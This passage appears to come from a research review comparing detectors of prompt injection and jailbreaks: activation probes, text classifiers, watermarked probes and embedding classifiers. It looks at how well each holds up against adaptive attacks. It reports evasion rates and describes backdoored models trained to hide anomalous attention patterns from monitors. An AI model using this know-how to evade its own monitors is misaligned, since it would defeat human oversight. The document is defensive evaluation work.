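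Attackers can evade some detectors using only the detector's feedback. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that 93% of the prompts from one attack that learns from a guardrail's feedback got past Prompt Guard. Probes can also fail this way. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, a probe on Llama caught every attack in two tests that exploited the probe's design without using its score, but it caught only 65% of the attacks selected for their low scores. A narrower probe on Mistral caught no adaptive attacks.

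### Why either detector might resist

Supporters of probes argue that an attack has to influence the protected model's computation to succeed. A probe reads that computation, so the attacker has to make the model obey while keeping its activations from looking harmful. With an external encoder, the attacker can instead look for wording that changes the embedding but has little effect on the protected model.

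As argued earlier, an external encoder may not share the protected model's weaknesses, and an attacker who has studied only the protected model has learned little about the encoder.

The argument for probes is incomplete because a linear probe uses one direction among thousands, and the direction that best predicts a property is often not the one that best controls the model's behaviour, as the steering experiments showed. Earlier research that Aremu and colleagues cite found that activations can look harmless to a detector while the model behaves harmfully.

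### A probe and a text classifier under attack

Wen, Liu and colleagues came close to testing the argument for probes directly in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026). They first looked for the layers that control whether Qwen3-4B obeys an injection. When the model was about to obey, they replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the average vector from cases where it had resisted. This rarely changed the outcome in the first 18 of the model's 36 layers, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about 90% of the time.

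They then trained a linear probe on layer 24 and compared it with ProtectAI's DeBERTa text classifier, which was fine-tuned to detect injections. The harmless cases for the AUROC comparison were 100 queries that used words typical of injections.

| Measure | Probe on layer 24 | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.709 |
| Recall on ordinary injections | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| Recall after an attack on the probe | 0.475 | 0.600 |

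(Both recall figures are at a 5% false-positive rate.)

The layer 24 probe also caught every injection in five kinds of disguised text, such as text with digits in place of letters. A probe on the first layer caught only 13% of the injections with digits. But a fully informed attack cut the layer 24 probe's recall by more than half while the model continued to obey the injections, even though the probe read a layer that influences the model's decision.

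The attack targeted only the probe, so DeBERTa's small loss shows that this way of evading the probe didn't also evade the text classifier. It doesn't show that text classifiers are more robust. The 70% loss in the jailbreak-judge test suggests that a direct attack on DeBERTa could have caused a far larger loss.

The test probably used only 40 attacks, since every recall figure is a multiple of 1/40. If so, DeBERTa's loss was a single attack, and the probe's recall of 0.475 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Wen and colleagues recommend using the probe alongside other detectors, not as a defence on its own.

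### Whether evasion weakens the attack

PIShield did much better against a fully informed attacker. Zou and colleagues tested it on 100 examples from each of four datasets, and it missed 2% in one dataset and none in the others. They suggest that the attacker's two goals may conflict, because wording that makes the model obey also makes the injection easier to detect.

However, they report only how many attacks PIShield missed, not how many the model obeyed, so the test doesn't measure this conflict. The search was also short. Even zero misses in 100 attacks is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3%. PIShield may also have had an easier task, because most of its harmless test documents contained no instructions, whereas Wen's probe had to distinguish injections from harmless queries with similar vocabulary.

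*BASIS* shows that an attack can sometimes evade the detector and still make the model obey. BASIS applies two probes to the model's attention weights and rejects an input only if the first detects an injection and the second predicts that the model will obey it. In the most damaging test, an attack on the second probe made Qwen3-8B obey in 45 of 50 cases. BASIS missed 12 of those 45, a miss rate of 27%, compared with 6% on ordinary attacks.

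The share of all attacks that succeeded despite BASIS rose much more, from 0.6% to 24%. Most of this increase came from the model obeying more of the adaptive attacks, whereas it had obeyed only 10% of the ordinary ones. In three other adaptive tests, the model obeyed at least 98% of the attacks, and BASIS caught every attack that the model obeyed. All these tests used one model and one task.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports a clearer conflict between evading the detector and succeeding in the attack. Its detector, which uses the model's internal refusal signals, still caught 84.3% of prompts under a fully informed attack. Only 7% of the attacks succeeded, because the prompts that evaded the detector had lost their harmful meaning. The paper concludes that an attacker can't suppress the refusal signal without erasing that meaning. But this attack prioritized evasion over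 success, and an attack that balanced the two differently might have kept more of the meaning.

If evading a detector does weaken attacks, detectors other than probes may also benefit. *RedVisor* (2026) describes a defence in which a language model writes out its reasoning about possible injections. An adaptive attack made that reasoning less accurate, but the attack success rate rose only from 3–4% to 4–7% across three models.

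### Adding a secret to the probe

Aremu and colleagues try to make a probe harder to copy with a method they call activation watermarking. They choose a secret random direction in activation space and fine-tune the protected model so that its activations move towards this direction when it writes a harmful reply and away from it otherwise. The detector measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction.

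The table compares the method with two guard models and an ordinary probe trained on the same data. It shows the share of harmful replies that each detector missed at a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker used the same search method in both columns, but in the second also practised on a substitute detector.

| Detector | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker practises on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
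| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| QwenGuard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Practicing on a substitute helped attackers against the ordinary probe, probably because anyone who trains a similar probe finds a similar direction. It didn't help against the guard models, but the substitute for both was a smaller version of QwenGuard. A real attacker could download an exact copy of either guard model and practice on that, so the second column probably understates how vulnerable they are.

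The watermark's 37% miss rate also overstates its security, because practising on the wrong secret makes the attacker do worse. An attacker who skips the practice evades the detector 68% of the time. If each detector faces the better of the two attacks, the watermark misses 68% and the others miss 88% to 93%. The watermark still has a substantial advantage, but a much smaller one than the second column suggests.

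Watermarking requires fine-tuning the protected model, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. It also lowered scores on most of seven standard benchmarks, by at most 2.2 percentage points. The attackers in this study never saw the deployed detector's outputs, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who do. An operator that blocks flagged replies reveals some of those outputs to attackers.

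### The missing tests of external embeddings

There are few comparable figures for external-embedding classifiers. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on frozen embeddings from a 33-million-parameter encoder and tested the best one on three kinds of jailbreak. It caught all 60 prompts with meaningless text added. It also caught all 100 encoded prompts when a preprocessing step decoded them first, but only 7% without that step. At the default threshold, it caught none of the 60 prompts that placed a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure.

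Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60, reportedly without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. That seems implausible, because the classifier's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 6% of harmless test prompts even at the higher threshold. In any case, an operator wouldn't know to lower the threshold before seeing the attack. Ahmed and colleagues say they didn't test attackers who know the encoder or the classifier.

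*GuardrailAgent* (2026) comes closer to an adaptive test. One part of its defence compares each prompt with known attacks by similarity, and the researchers reworded jailbreaks to reduce that similarity. More jailbreaks got past this part, but the whole system's detection rate improved, perhaps because the rewording made the other parts more likely to flag the prompts. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also warns that attackers can adapt to similarity detectors, but doesn't measure the effect.

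*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports that a direct attack left classifiers on frozen embeddings close to guessing, and that correcting the embeddings reduced the damage. None of these results shows whether an embedding classifier is more or less robust than a probe. Testing this would require attacks of equal strength on both detectors, using the same texts and false-positive rate.

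### When the protected model evades the detector

The protected model could also be the adversary. A model with a hidden goal might learn to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. An external encoder has an advantage here, because the protected model can change a text's embedding only by writing different text. But the encoder can't tell a false denial from an identically worded honest one.

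In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) simulated evasive models. They took five open models that misbehaved when a trigger appeared in the prompt and trained them to make their internal attention patterns look similar with and without the trigger. Their defence, SafetyNet, combines four detectors that each learn a different description of normal attention patterns. It raises an alarm if any detector flags a pattern as abnormal.

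SafetyNet's average accuracy fell from 98.9% to 89.8% after the evasion training. The drop was largest for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 69.1%. The reported AUROC stayed at 100% for every model, so the detector could still rank the cases perfectly, and a better threshold might have recovered much of the loss. On Llama-3-8B, some evasion also made the model easier for one of the four detectors to catch, raising that detector's accuracy from 34% to 100%.

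Letting any one detector raise the alarm also increases false alarms. Chaudhary and Barez set each detector's threshold two standard deviations above the average score for normal cases. If those scores follow a bell curve, each detector flags 2.3% of normal cases, and the four together could flag up to about 9%. On Anthropic's sleeper-agent data they used half a standard deviation, so a single detector would flag about 31%. They report 82% average accuracy on that data, but in their discussion of limitations they put every method below 38%, so the result is uncertain.

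The researchers used direct access to these models' weights to train them to evade detection; the models didn't decide to do so themselves. Chaudhary and Barez argue that a model could make similar changes by reasoning, while its weights stay fixed, but they didn't test this.

### Two detectors against one attack

SafetyNet's four detectors all read the protected model's internals. An operator could instead combine a probe with a text classifier and flag a text if either one does. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their recalls. If they miss attacks independently, the combined recall is

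$$r = 1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

If the probe and the text classifier miss attacks independently, the recalls that Wen and colleagues measured after the attack on the probe give a combined recall of $1 - 0.525 \times 0.400 = 0.79$. The combined recall could range from 0.60, if the text classifier already catches every attack that the probe catches, to 1, if it catches every attack that the probe misses. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the misses overlap.

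The combined false-positive rate is between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. It is 9.75% if they are independent. On the agent platform from earlier, with 10,000 attacks among a million tool outputs, the text classifier alone would catch 6,000 attacks and raise 49,500 false alarms. If the two detectors' errors are independent, adding the probe would catch another 1,900 attacks and raise about 47,000 more false alarms. The operator could raise both thresholds to avoid the extra false alarms, but would then catch fewer attacks.

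A cascade that starts with the probe does worse in this situation, because its recall can't exceed the probe's 0.475. If the two stages missed attacks independently, its recall would be 0.285. An operator could also send a random sample of unflagged texts to the second stage. This would stop few attacks directly, but could reveal that the probe had started to miss them.

These calculations assume that the attacker ignores the text classifier. A fully informed attacker would try to evade both detectors at once, which should be harder, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. The nearest evidence comes from Aremu and colleagues, who looked for attacks that could pass four watermark detectors with different secret directions. They found that 1.6% of candidates produced a harmful reply and passed all four, close to the 1.9% expected if each detector independently missed 37%.

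The secret directions were random, so there was good reason to expect their misses to be nearly independent. A probe and a text classifier may have more in common, since both may react to the same alarming words. *Activation Monitoring*, an early workshop paper, reports that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, and that probes were more robust at every level of attacker access. But errors that are uncorrelated on ordinary attacks could become correlated once an attacker targets both detectors. Anthropic's red-teaming of its production system doesn't settle this either, because it tested the system as a whole and didn't measure how often the probe and the text monitor missed the same attack.
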